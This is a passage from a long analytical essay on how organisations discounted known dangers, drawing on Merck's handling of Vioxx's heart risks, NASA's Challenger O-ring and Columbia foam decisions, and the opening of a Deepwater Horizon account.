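Estimates of the harm vary widely. David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the FDA, first estimated 27,785 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths, in a memo described in California Healthline's *FDA Officials Delayed, Discounted Study on Safety Risks of Vioxx*. In 2005 he and his colleagues raised the figure to between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They started from 106.7 million prescriptions and assumed that high doses multiplied the risk by five, as in VIGOR, and standard doses by two, as in APPROVe. The first assumption gives naproxen no protective effect. The second is much higher than their own result in Californian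 patients, where standard doses raised the risk by 23 percent compared with people who had stopped taking painkillers, an increase that was not statistically significant. The total could therefore be far below 88,000 but still in the tens of thousands.

### What Merck's managers believed

Lawsuits later brought out about 20 million pages of internal documents, according to Prospect's *How Merck made a killing*. The most damaging is an email of 9 March 2000 from Edward Scolnick, the head of Merck's research laboratories. He wrote that the cardiovascular events "are clearly there" and were "mechanism based as we worried it was", meaning that the way the drug worked caused them. He also called them infrequent and compared them with the known side effects of other successful Merck drugs. After seeing the VIGOR data, he discussed patenting a version of Vioxx with an added ingredient to reduce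 clotting.

Scolnick then seemed less sure. In January 2001 he told the chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, that it was "IMPOSSIBLE TO PROVE" that naproxen explained the whole difference. According to testimony reported in Insurance Journal's *Merck Scientist Testifies on Concerns About Vioxx Safety, Pressure from FDA* (2005), he had worried about the drug's heart safety but also resented the FDA's pressure for warnings.

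In August 2001 Morrison, another member of Merck's staff, called one internal analysis "wishful thinking, not a critical interpretation of the data". California Healthline's *Merck Officials Reportedly Ignored Conclusion About Death in Vioxx Trial* describes emails in which Reicin pressed a colleague to change his opinion about a patient's death "so that we don't raise concerns". Merck recorded the cause of death as unknown. Meanwhile the company issued a press release about the "favorable cardiovascular safety profile" of Vioxx and trained its sales staff to dodge questions about heart attacks.

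Merck's managers, like Grünenthal's, may have played down the evidence because they thought the danger was exaggerated. The naproxen explanation made that belief easy to keep. Each new result could be made to fit the explanation, and the people judging the fit stood to lose a great deal if they rejected it. They could keep believing it without deceiving themselves about any single fact, as long as they asked only whether it could be true. Patients needed to know whether it was likely enough to justify risking a heart attack.

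### Merck's defence and the legal outcome

According to Medical Xpress (2009), Gilmartin told a Senate committee in November 2004 that until APPROVe, the combined trials had shown no difference between Vioxx and placebo. Merck's pooled analyses supported this claim, though they measured different outcomes from those Ross used. Gilmartin also testified that his wife had taken Vioxx until the day it was withdrawn, which suggests he did not believe it was dangerous.

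Merck's board commissioned an investigation by John Martin, a former federal judge, who concluded in 2006 that senior managers had acted with integrity and had legitimate reasons for their decisions. Martin had wide access to documents and staff, but Merck was paying him. His report is useful evidence of how the managers explained their decisions, but it is weaker evidence that they were right.

In November 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the injury claims, without admitting fault. Four years later it agreed to plead guilty to a misdemeanour and to pay $950 million in criminal and civil penalties. The plea concerned Merck's promotion of Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use, and it did not establish that anyone had knowingly sold a dangerous drug.

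### The 2007 drug-safety law

Congress responded with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of September 2007. Before then the FDA had to negotiate the wording of labels and had little power to make a company run a new trial of a drug already on sale, short of threatening to withdraw approval. The Act let the agency order safety studies and label changes, and fine companies that refused. It also required companies to post the results of many trials publicly. With these powers the FDA could have demanded a placebo trial in 2001 and cut short the 22 months of negotiation.

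The Act also required the FDA to build a system for searching the medical and insurance records of 100 million patients. The agency had relied mainly on reports sent in by doctors. This works badly for something as common as a heart attack, because few doctors suspect the drug. In October 2000 those reports contained 99 usable cases of clotting for Vioxx and 102 for its rival Celebrex, so they gave no sign that Vioxx was worse.

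The FDA had to take a warning seriously before it would use its new powers, and the law could not make officials believe an ambiguous result. Congress also left decisions about drugs on the market with the part of the agency that had approved them, despite proposals for an independent safety centre. Graham and a co-author had accused FDA officials of obstructing their Vioxx study.

### Verdicts by date

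When Merck launched Vioxx in May 1999, the heart risk was undetected, although the company's scientists suspected it. They had a biological argument but no trial showing harm, and stopping the launch would have required new evidence. Merck had some reason to look harder, as thalidomide's maker did with the drug's use in pregnancy.

From March 2000 Merck's managers discounted the risk. Scolnick came closest to knowingly accepting it, because he initially believed that the drug was causing heart attacks, but he seems to have thought them too rare to matter much. Gilmartin had Scolnick's doubts in writing by 31 January 2001, so the problem was not a failure to pass on information. The case that Merck knowingly accepted the risk is stronger after April 2001, when the company had data on the deaths in the Alzheimer's trials, but the documents do not show that the people in charge believed the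 drug caused those deaths.

The FDA was discounting the risk by February 2001. Its reviewers had the VIGOR data and knew the naproxen theory was unproven, yet in April 2002 the agency approved Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis, the disease the VIGOR patients had.

In September 2004 Merck withdrew Vioxx within days of learning the APPROVe result, which naproxen could not explain. This suggests that Merck had kept selling Vioxx because it did not believe the risk was real. But an outside safety board had already recommended stopping the trial, so Merck could hardly have kept selling the drug whatever it believed.

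## Challenger: a seal problem that became routine

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel booster rockets. The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate, traced the leak to a weakness that engineers had measured in 1977.

Unlike Merck, which had one alarming trial to explain away, NASA had repeated warnings. Its booster seals showed heat damage on 14 of the 24 flights before Challenger, though the crew came home each time. The Commission concluded that managers at NASA and its contractor failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and "finally treated it as an acceptable flight risk". Despite that wording, most of the managers who testified had expected the seals to hold, which suggests that they discounted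 the risk rather than knowingly accepted it.

### The joint and the 1977 test

Morton Thiokol, a company with a rocket plant in Utah, built each booster from steel cylinders packed with fuel. A lip on one cylinder fitted into a groove on the next, and two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed the gap between them. Putty shielded the rings from the heat. At ignition, rising pressure was supposed to push the first ring tightly into the gap. The second ring was meant as a backup.

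In 1977 Thiokol tested a booster case by filling it with water at one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. Its engineers had calculated that pressure would close the joint, but the metal parts bent away from each other by up to 0.052 inches, an effect called joint rotation. The engineers doubted that this would cause much trouble and planned no further tests of it.

Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, disagreed. In October 1977 he called leaving the design alone "unacceptable". He then wrote two memos, which his branch chief John Miller signed. In the first, Ray warned that hot gas could leak and cause a "catastrophic failure", and in the second he reported that the backup ring could lose contact with the metal altogether. The Rogers Commission found no reply to either memo, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

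### "Criticality 1" and the waiver

NASA kept a list of parts whose failure could destroy a shuttle. In 1980 it listed the joint as Criticality 1R, where the R stood for redundant, meaning that the part had a backup. According to the same entry, however, nobody knew whether the second ring would seal once the pressure passed 40 percent of its maximum. New tests in 1982 persuaded Marshall's managers that Ray had been right about this, and on 17 December they changed the listing to Criticality 1, which meant that the joint officially had no backup. The entry listed the effect of a failure as the loss of the mission, the vehicle and the crew.

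Shuttle rules required a system like this to survive a single failure, so NASA needed a waiver to keep flying. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed it on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. He told the Commission that people in the programme thought of the booster as "probably one of the least worrisome things we had". Glynn Lunney, who ran the shuttle programme office in Houston, had also approved the waiver. He assumed the second ring would fail only in the rare joint whose parts were all at the loose end of their permitted sizes. In its written case for keeping the design, Thiokol cited a test in which the second ring seemed likely to stay in place. Some paperwork at Thiokol and Marshall still described the joint as 1R long afterwards.

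### Damage becomes expected

Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, it eroded one of them to a depth of 0.053 inches. That ring was in a field joint, a joint assembled at the launch site, and the erosion was the deepest found in any field joint before the accident. Marshall did not report it at headquarters' review for the next flight.

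Erosion attracted more attention after a flight in February 1984 damaged two rings. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. NASA flew again with that margin of about 5 percent. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, later told the Commission that the margin was a factor of two and a half. In a newer test, a ring had sealed with 0.125 inches missing, and he compared that with the worst damage seen in a field joint rather than the worst damage predicted.

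Part of the damage came from a safety check in which workers pumped air between the two rings before each flight to look for leaks. Putty could hide a faulty ring, so NASA raised the air pressure in steps from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch to blow through it. But the air left holes in the putty, and at ignition the holes focused hot gas onto the ring. Field-joint damage had appeared on one of the first nine flights, and after the change it appeared on more than half. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12 percent to 56 and then 88 percent. Mulloy and Thiokol's Brian Russell both testified that they had understood the connection between the higher pressure and the damage. They preferred erosion, which they thought they could predict, to the risk of missing a faulty ring.

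The shuttle launched on 24 January 1985 with its joints at 53°F, the coldest launch so far. Gas got past the first ring in two field joints and blackened the grease behind it, and for the first time heat reached a second ring. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made such leaks more likely and that the next flight might have the same trouble, but concluded that this was "not desirable" but "acceptable". Mulloy presented Thiokol's 18-page analysis to the shuttle projects office at Marshall, while headquarters got a single page that did not mention temperature.

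Thiokol then tested how quickly a squeezed ring springs back when the metal moves away from it. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the testers stopped after ten minutes. In a real launch, the second ring had little chance of sealing after about a third of a second.

### A launch constraint, waived every time

In June 1985 Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that the first ring had never sealed. It had lost 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum, and gas had started to erode the second ring. Mulloy responded with a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until engineers had either solved the problem or shown why it would not recur. He then waived it for six flights in a row, and again for *Challenger*'s last flight.

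Mulloy attributed the April damage to a bad ring that workers could have missed because they had checked that joint at only 100 pounds of pressure. They now used 200. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to him that if the erosion calculation had failed for the nozzle, he should have doubted it for the field joints too. NASA's rules also required Marshall to report the constraint to the programme office in Houston, but apparently no one there heard of it.

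Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, wrote to his vice-president on 31 July that a similar failure in a field joint could cost lives. Thiokol set up a task force, but it was short of staff and met resistance inside the company. One of its members, Robert Ebeling, opened an October report with "HELP!". By then he thought Thiokol should stop shipping boosters, though he testified that he had not told "the right people".

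Headquarters heard a detailed history of the erosion on 19 August 1985, and Thiokol and Marshall advised that it was safe to keep flying. The Commission thought the history alone should have led officials to require a repair before the next launch. In December, Russell drafted a request to close the erosion problem in NASA's tracking system, although nobody had fixed the erosion. Asked why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's staff marked the problem closed five days before *Challenger* flew. Mulloy called the closure a mistake.

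### The teleconference

On 27 January 1986, the forecast temperature for the next morning's launch was about 26°F. Thiokol's engineers in Utah prepared charts that afternoon and presented them by telephone that evening to Marshall and to managers at the Kennedy Space Center. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended not launching with the rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which any shuttle had flown.

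According to testimony to the Rogers Commission, someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he could not. Someone else pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a 75°F launch. Boisjoly replied that the soot from the cold flight was blacker and there was far more of it. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. He did not deny asking whether the company wanted him to wait until April, but said he was quoted out of context.

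Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through their evidence again, with a sketch and photographs, until both felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided without the engineers, and Thiokol recommended launching.

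Mason testified that the discussion was swayed by tests in which rings had sealed even with 0.125 inches cut out of them, which suggested that the first ring could survive some leakage while it moved into place. But those tests were at ordinary temperatures. Mulloy also had two tests in which a ring sealed at 30°F, though in a laboratory device rather than a booster joint, and test firings of whole motors at temperatures down to 40°F. The managers therefore had some evidence for their position, but nobody had fired a motor at temperatures as low as those forecast.

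Lund gave a different account of his change of mind. In earlier reviews, Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that it was ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and he only noticed the switch several days later. Boisjoly described the same reversal of the burden of proof. Frances Kelsey had been able to hold up thalidomide because Merrell had to fill the gaps in the evidence, whereas Thiokol's engineers had one evening to supply the missing evidence about a temperature at which no shuttle had flown.

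When the call resumed, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, had already been arguing with Mulloy off the line. McDonald said he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a flight outside the limits of the motor's testing. Later that night Mulloy phoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, to warn him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters, but he did not mention the O-rings. The launch director, the head of space flight at headquarters and Aldrich all testified that they never knew Thiokol had objected.

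### Leaving out the undamaged flights

The managers and engineers had compared temperatures only among the seven flights with damaged field joints, which launched at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. On a plot, these points look scattered, and it seems reasonable to conclude that damage can happen at any temperature. The Commission drew a second plot that included the undamaged flights, which made the relationship between temperature and damage obvious.

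| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with field-joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

One of the twenty warm flights lost its boosters at sea, so inspectors examined boosters from 23 flights. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 250. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the dividing line between cold and warm was chosen after seeing the results. But anyone with the flight records and a sheet of graph paper could have drawn the second plot that evening. Boisjoly's side did not draw it either, and argued mainly from the contrast between one cold flight and one warm one.

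In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used the same 23 flights to estimate what a careful analyst could have predicted. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard way to estimate how the probability of an event changes with a variable such as temperature. At 31°F, the temperature of *Challenger*'s joints, they put the chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 13 percent or more. They estimated that waiting for 60°F would have cut it to about 2 percent. The 13 percent figure is less certain because 31°F is 22 degrees below the coldest earlier launch, so the estimate depends on the trend continuing at temperatures with no flight data.

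With a 13 percent risk, *Challenger* might well have survived. NASA would then have had another successful flight on record, at a lower temperature than any before it, and the next objection to a cold launch would have been harder to make.

### Vaughan's explanation

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the Commission's documents and conducting interviews for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She first suspected that managers had broken rules under pressure, but found that the waivers, which looked like violations, were a procedure set out in NASA's own rules.

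Vaughan's explanation, the normalization of deviance, is a cycle. A flight comes back with unexpected damage. Engineers formally recognise the damage as a danger, analyse it, find a reason to think it is limited and recommend flying again. When the next shuttle returns safely, they come to expect the damage, and they compare later damage with this new normal rather than with the original design, which allowed none. Each step is small, and someone competent approves it. Vaughan also thought that information gets hidden in a large organisation without anyone meaning to hide it, because each level passes a shorter version to the one above, as happened to the 18 pages on cold.

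She argued that the managers on the telephone were not "amoral calculators" who knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. They applied NASA's usual demand for numbers to an argument that had few. Boisjoly's testimony partly supports her. He was the engineer who fought hardest against the launch, but he too had come to accept some seal erosion. He said that Thiokol's tests of the first 170 milliseconds after ignition had been his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal weather.

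Experiments on near misses suggest why safe returns were so persuasive. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a fictional project manager whose mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both higher than the one who failed. In a second experiment, students operating a simulated Mars rover decided each day whether to risk damaging its wheels. All of them saw the failure data, but the group that also read a paragraph about earlier near misses chose the riskier option more often. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the near misses had lowered the risk these students felt, as distinct from the risk they calculated.

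In *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, the security writer Schneier describes later work by the same two researchers and Matthew Cronin. The three found that people underestimate a danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, but become more careful when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. People could see a burned O-ring either way. The rover simulation differed from the Challenger decision, however, because the rover carried no crew and the students had no engineer like Boisjoly on the telephone.

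The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the Commission, called NASA's reasoning "a kind of Russian roulette". In an appendix to its report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on a given flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He noted that at the managers' figure, NASA could have launched every day for 300 years and expected to lose one shuttle. The flight record could not have justified that figure, because even if the true risk was 1 in 100, NASA had a 79 percent chance of completing its first 24 flights without a loss.

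### Pressure and silence

The Rogers Commission was harder on the managers than Vaughan was. It concluded that Thiokol's management changed its position at Marshall's urging, against the views of its own engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer". It also criticised Marshall for trying to settle serious problems internally instead of reporting them higher up, a weakness that NASA's later reforms did not fix. Boisjoly said he felt pressure from the tone of the call, but Mason denied that Marshall's remarks made much difference to him.

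In Vaughan's account, pressure works slowly, by shaping what people come to regard as normal. This explains the years from 1981 to 1985 better than it explains the half-hour in which Thiokol changed its recommendation. By then the engineers had said plainly that this launch was not normal, and Lund had agreed with them. Normalization can explain why Mulloy found their argument weak, but it doesn't fully explain why Lund reversed his position. The most likely additional cause is the wish to satisfy a customer.

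### Who believed what

The joint's weakness was undetected until the 1977 water test. After that, Thiokol discounted the risk, and so did Marshall's managers, despite Ray's warnings to them. Ray, Boisjoly, Thompson and McDonald each believed at different times that the joint was dangerous, but none of them had the authority to stop a launch.

The middle managers at Marshall discounted the risk. Mulloy comes nearest to having accepted it, because he imposed the launch constraint himself and later told the Commission that he had not understood the damage behind it. But he believed that the stronger leak check had dealt with the cause, and on the night before the launch he still thought the first ring would seal. Hardy had said he would not overrule a refusal from Thiokol, so Thiokol's managers were also deciding whether to launch. Lund is the hardest of them to classify. He first advised against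 the launch, then supported it later in the same call without any new evidence about cold joints. By his own account he feared the unknown rather than expecting a failure, so he accepted an uncertainty more than a danger he believed in. That still counts as discounting here, though a harsher judge could reasonably call it acceptance.

The warning about the cold never reached Aldrich and the other top officials. The launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had known. Headquarters has less of an excuse over the seal erosion, because its staff attended the August 1985 briefing and accepted the advice to keep flying.

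The signed waivers are good evidence that the men who signed them had been told of the hazard, but they do not make this a case of accepted risk. Weeks and Lunney signed a waiver under which a single failure could kill the crew, and both testified that they did not expect that failure. Mulloy explained that he waived his own constraint by presenting the latest damage at a review and showing that it was still within past experience. Testimony given after seven deaths is weaker evidence of what they believed, since every witness had a reason to say he had expected a safe flight. But it agrees with letters and memos from before the accident, in which the Rogers Commission found that Marshall's project managers thought they had ample margin.

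## Columbia: the same agency, warned and reformed

On 1 February 2003, seventeen years after *Challenger*, the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up sixteen minutes before it was due to land, killing all seven people on board. A piece of insulating foam had broken through the front edge of the left wing during the launch on 16 January, and engineers had spent much of the flight trying to get images of the damage. NASA had reorganised its safety staff after *Challenger*, so the second accident is a fairly direct test of whether a new safety office stops managers from discounting a danger.

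### Foam that was not supposed to come off

The shuttle's external tank held liquid oxygen and hydrogen so cold that ice would have formed on bare metal and broken off in flight. An inch or two of foam prevented this. Workers shaped thicker foam by hand over some fittings. These thicker pieces included the "bipod ramps" near the struts that joined the tank to the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew.

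NASA's original design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the crew, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). The orbiter's heat shield had to withstand impacts of only 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a one-ounce weight dropped an inch. By the Board's figures for size, density and speed, the foam that hit *Columbia* carried more than 12,000 foot-pounds, though it struck at a shallow angle and delivered only part of that energy to the wing.

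Debris hit the orbiter on every flight. After the first one, in 1981, workers replaced more than 300 heat-shield tiles, and engineers said they would have hesitated to clear the launch if they had known about the debris beforehand. Foam loss is visible on 65 of the 79 flights with usable pictures. But crews kept returning safely, and NASA's staff came to see foam as a "turnaround" problem, meaning something to repair between flights.

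The paperwork changed accordingly. In 1983, after the first known loss of foam from a bipod ramp, NASA logged an "in-flight anomaly", which managers had to resolve before the next launch. They repaired the orbiter and closed the anomaly with documents that did not address why the foam had come off. In 1992, a 26-inch piece of ramp foam caused the largest area of tile damage up to then. One NASA office labelled this an "accepted flight risk" and another said it was not a safety issue. Under NASA's definitions, both labels required people to understand the threat, and an accepted risk also had to be unlikely to recur. Neither condition was met, because nobody really knew why the foam came off and it kept happening.

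The nearest miss came in 1988, when debris from a booster's nose cap hit *Atlantis* and knocked off a tile. A thick aluminium plate happened to lie underneath, and the commander later told the Board that hot gas might have burned through without it.

Managers had some grounds for optimism. In a 1990 study, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck estimated the chance of losing an orbiter to tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per flight, with debris responsible for about 40 percent of that risk. But the study covered only tiles, and the foam that struck *Columbia* hit a reinforced carbon-carbon panel on the front edge of the wing.

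The Board described this history as normalization of deviance, the process Diane Vaughan had identified in the *Challenger* case. Vaughan largely wrote the Board's chapter comparing the two accidents, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), so the Board's description is not independent support for her theory.

### October 2002

On 7 October 2002 a foot-long piece of ramp foam came off *Atlantis*'s tank and gouged the insulation on a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended logging an in-flight anomaly, as the agency had done after every earlier ramp loss it had noticed. Ron Dittemore, the shuttle programme manager, chaired the meeting that decided against it. Instead, the tank project got an "action" to find the cause and propose a fix, but did not have to finish before the next launch. The deadline later slipped until after *Columbia*'s flight.

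At the review for the next launch, the tank project's manager argued that foam had never been a safety-of-flight issue and that the ramp's design had not changed. In fact it had. The safety office at NASA headquarters put the chance of the ramp keeping its foam at 99 percent. It got this figure by counting only the flights since the last loss it knew of, and by averaging in the right-hand ramp, which had never been seen to lose foam. NASA actually knew of four losses from the left ramp, in 71 flights with good enough pictures. At that rate, the chance of another loss in the next two flights was about one in nine. (The Board later found two more losses in old pictures.)

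Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, questioned the reasoning, and the review changed the label from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to "accepted risk". NASA changed neither the tank nor its hazard analysis. A delay would have kept a space station crew in orbit past its 180-day limit and threatened the 19 February 2004 deadline for completing the station's core. Headquarters had sent managers a screensaver that counted down to that date.

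### Three requests for pictures

The day after *Columbia*'s launch, photo analysts saw the foam hit the wing. They had never seen such a large piece strike so late in the ascent, and no camera showed the damage. Their chair, Bob Page, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, to have the military photograph the wing in orbit. By late afternoon, before anyone had analysed the strike, senior managers had decided it was not a safety issue and could wait until after the holiday weekend.

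Engineers from NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team. On 21 January, Bob White, a contractor manager with staff on the team, asked Lambert Austin, NASA's head of shuttle systems integration, how to get pictures. That afternoon the team's NASA co-chair, Rodney Rocha, emailed his own engineering managers: "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

Hale and Austin each approached the Defense Department informally. On 22 January Austin told Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team that ran the flight, about his approach. Ham phoned several managers to ask whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures, and none did. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it.

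According to notes the Board obtained, Ham said "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it". She also worried that turning the shuttle for the pictures would interrupt experiments. Managers doubted the pictures would be sharp enough, but nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance to find out how sharp they would be. Ham later said publicly that she had not known the team wanted the pictures.

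A week later, William Readdy, a senior official at NASA headquarters, accepted an offer of military pictures, but only at low priority because Ham's team had found no safety issue. The military took no pictures. According to testimony published by SpaceRef, the government's imagery agency made offers and asked NASA how urgent the matter was.

### A model built for smaller debris

Meanwhile, Boeing's analysts used a formula called Crater to estimate how deeply the foam could have cut into a tile. The predicted depth increases with the debris's size, density and speed, and decreases with the tile's strength and density. *Columbia*'s foam was within the formula's range for density and speed, but it was about 400 times the volume of the largest test pieces. The engineer who ran the formula had used it only twice before and had reservations, but he did not consult Boeing's more experienced analysts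 in California.

Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tile. The team discounted this because Crater had overestimated damage in tests with small debris and did not account for the tile's tougher lower layer. Nobody had checked whether these arguments held for a piece this large.

For the carbon panels, the team used a similar formula based on tests with ice. It predicted that debris would penetrate a panel at angles above 15 degrees, and one of the team's scenarios had foam hitting a panel at 21 degrees. The team judged that foam would not get through because it is less dense than ice. Sally Ride, who served on both this inquiry and the *Challenger* one, said at a briefing recorded by SpaceRef that there had been very little discussion of the panels. The engineers who wanted pictures had also discounted signs of danger in their own calculations.

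### Proof before evidence

On 22 January the team's other co-chair, Pam Madera, learned that managers would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need". When the Board later asked team members what this meant, most of them shrugged. They needed pictures to estimate the damage, but could get them only by showing that the damage was serious. Thiokol's engineers had only one evening to prove that *Challenger* was unsafe, whereas the *Columbia* team had more than a week but needed permission to collect the evidence.

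Rocha drafted an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to go over his managers' heads. Others on the team told investigators that they had feared ridicule. The team also mistook Ham's decision for a final answer to its own request, when she had been reacting to calls from Hale and Austin.

On 24 January so many engineers came to hear the team's results that some stood in the hallway. The team reported no safety-of-flight issue but stressed how uncertain this was. Don McCormack, who managed the flight's engineering support, then summarised the findings for Ham's team without the engineers' charts. He mentioned the uncertainty, but Ham focused on whether the damage would mean anything more than replacing tiles. Two days later, after further analysis, Rocha also wrote that there was no safety issue. Mission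 Control had already told the crew that there was "absolutely no concern for entry".

The Board recommended routinely photographing every shuttle in orbit. This would help more than asking managers to be open-minded, because engineers could check for damage without first having to persuade anyone.

### Could NASA have saved the crew?

Ham was probably wrong that nothing could be done. At the Board's request, NASA worked out what it could have tried if it had found the hole early. The crew could have stayed in orbit until 15 February, when they would have run out of canisters for removing carbon dioxide from the air. NASA could have launched *Atlantis* by 10 February if it had worked around the clock, without skipping any necessary tests, and *Columbia*'s crew could have crossed over in spacesuits. The Board called this "challenging but feasible". It would have worked only if nothing went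 wrong in preparing *Atlantis*, which would have faced the same risk from foam. The alternative was to patch the wing with scrap metal and ice, which NASA rated as high risk.

The rescue depended on confirming the damage before the flight's seventh day, 22 January, the day Ham stopped the request. Pictures alone might not have been enough to confirm it. In NASA's scenario they were inconclusive, and astronauts found the hole on a spacewalk on the fifth day. Page's request on 17 January came in time for that schedule, but the two requests on 21 January left almost no time. Better information would have given the crew a real but uncertain chance of rescue, and taking the pictures would have disrupted little beyond some experiments.

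### Why the 1986 safety office did not help

After *Challenger*, the Rogers Commission called for a safety office that had direct authority across NASA and was independent of the programmes it checked. NASA created a headquarters office in July 1986, but its head had no direct authority over safety work elsewhere in the agency. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, safety staff at the field centres still depended on the programmes for money. One official at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters, and had to give a supposedly independent assessment of his own work.

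Government auditors warned NASA in 1990 that its safety organisation was not independent, and a review in 1999 repeated the criticism. In 2002 a task force proposed giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" to each launch, so that it could block the launch.

But lack of power was only part of the problem. The headquarters safety office had produced the misleading 99 percent figure. During *Columbia*'s flight, one of its managers raised the question of pictures with O'Connor, who left the decision to the shuttle managers. Safety officials who believed that foam was harmless would have had no reason to use a veto. They also needed money and staff to test that belief, for example by firing foam at a carbon panel, as the Board did after the accident.

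### The independent technical authority

In 2003 the Board recommended that an independent technical authority control the technical requirements and decide when to waive them. This would take that power away from programme managers, who have to worry about cost and schedule. The model was the US Navy, whose nuclear-powered ships had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. That record suggests the structure helps, but the Board chose organisations to study for their good safety records and did not look for ones with the same structure and bad records.

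NASA was slow to set up the authority. The Return to Flight Task Group (2004), which monitored NASA's response, found in an interim report that the authority was still in planning and "a long time away from evaluation". NASA later gave the role to its chief engineer.

NASA removed the ramp foam that had destroyed *Columbia*, but in June 2005 the Return to Flight Task Group still rated the recommendation on debris from the tank "Not Met". Spaceflight Now reported that engineers could not say precisely how dangerous the ice was, and that senior managers agreed the risk was acceptable. NASA (2005) cited its decision to delay the next launch as a sign of better judgement. Some of the task group's members called the agency's efforts disappointing, according to *Independent Task Group Stands Down, Members Criticize NASA's Return to Flight Work*. When *Discovery* flew that July, a large piece of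 foam came off a different part of the tank and missed the orbiter.

The shuttle program made 22 more flights after *Columbia* without another loss. But two of its first 113 flights had ended in the loss of a shuttle, and at that rate it had about a two in three chance of completing 22 more safely even if nothing had improved. The flight record therefore cannot show whether the new authority worked. The evidence is much clearer that the 1986 office did not stop NASA from discounting the danger.

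### The years of foam loss and the sixteen days

From 1981 to 2002, NASA's shuttle managers discounted the risk from foam. They knew that debris could badly damage the heat shield, but because shuttles kept landing safely, they came to believe it was a repair problem. The weakness of the carbon panels is closer to an undetected risk. As with thalidomide in pregnancy, the evidence was missing partly because nobody had tested for it, in this case by hitting the panels with large pieces of foam. The "accepted risk" label of October 2002 was only formal acceptance. Ham attended that review without objecting and called its reasoning "lousy" during *Columbia*'s flight, but she may still have believed its conclusion.

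During the sixteen days, Ham and the other senior managers discounted the risk again. This time the engineers' doubts also reached them late and in a weakened form, partly because the managers didn't ask for them. A few hours after the request was cancelled, Austin warned Ham in writing that foam damage could destroy an orbiter and listed the carbon panels among the critical areas. Ham therefore knew that foam could kill a crew, but she didn't believe that this piece would do so.

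The sorting rule is harder to apply to her belief that nothing could be done. Even if she had believed the wing was badly damaged, she might have refused the pictures because she thought the crew was beyond help. To change her decision, someone might have had to persuade her both that the danger was real and that a rescue was worth trying.

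## Deepwater Horizon: several kinds of failure in one accident

On the night of 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon*. Eleven people died, the rig sank two days later, and the well leaked for 87 days, according to WorkBoat's *Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer failed due to unrecognized pipe buckling, report says*.

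BP designed the well and directed the work, Transocean owned the rig and supplied its crew, and Halliburton supplied the cement. In *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling traced most of the mistakes to poor management at these three companies. But what the managers and crews knew varied widely from one failed barrier to the next.

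### How a rig leaves a well

Oil and gas lie in porous rock under high pressure. While drilling, the crew holds them back by filling the hole with a heavy fluid called mud, which must be heavy enough to keep oil and gas out of the well but not so heavy that it cracks the rock and leaks away. The crew also lines the hole with steel pipe, called casing, and pumps cement down the inside. The cement comes out at the bottom and rises into the gap between the steel and the rock, where it should set and seal off the oil and gas.

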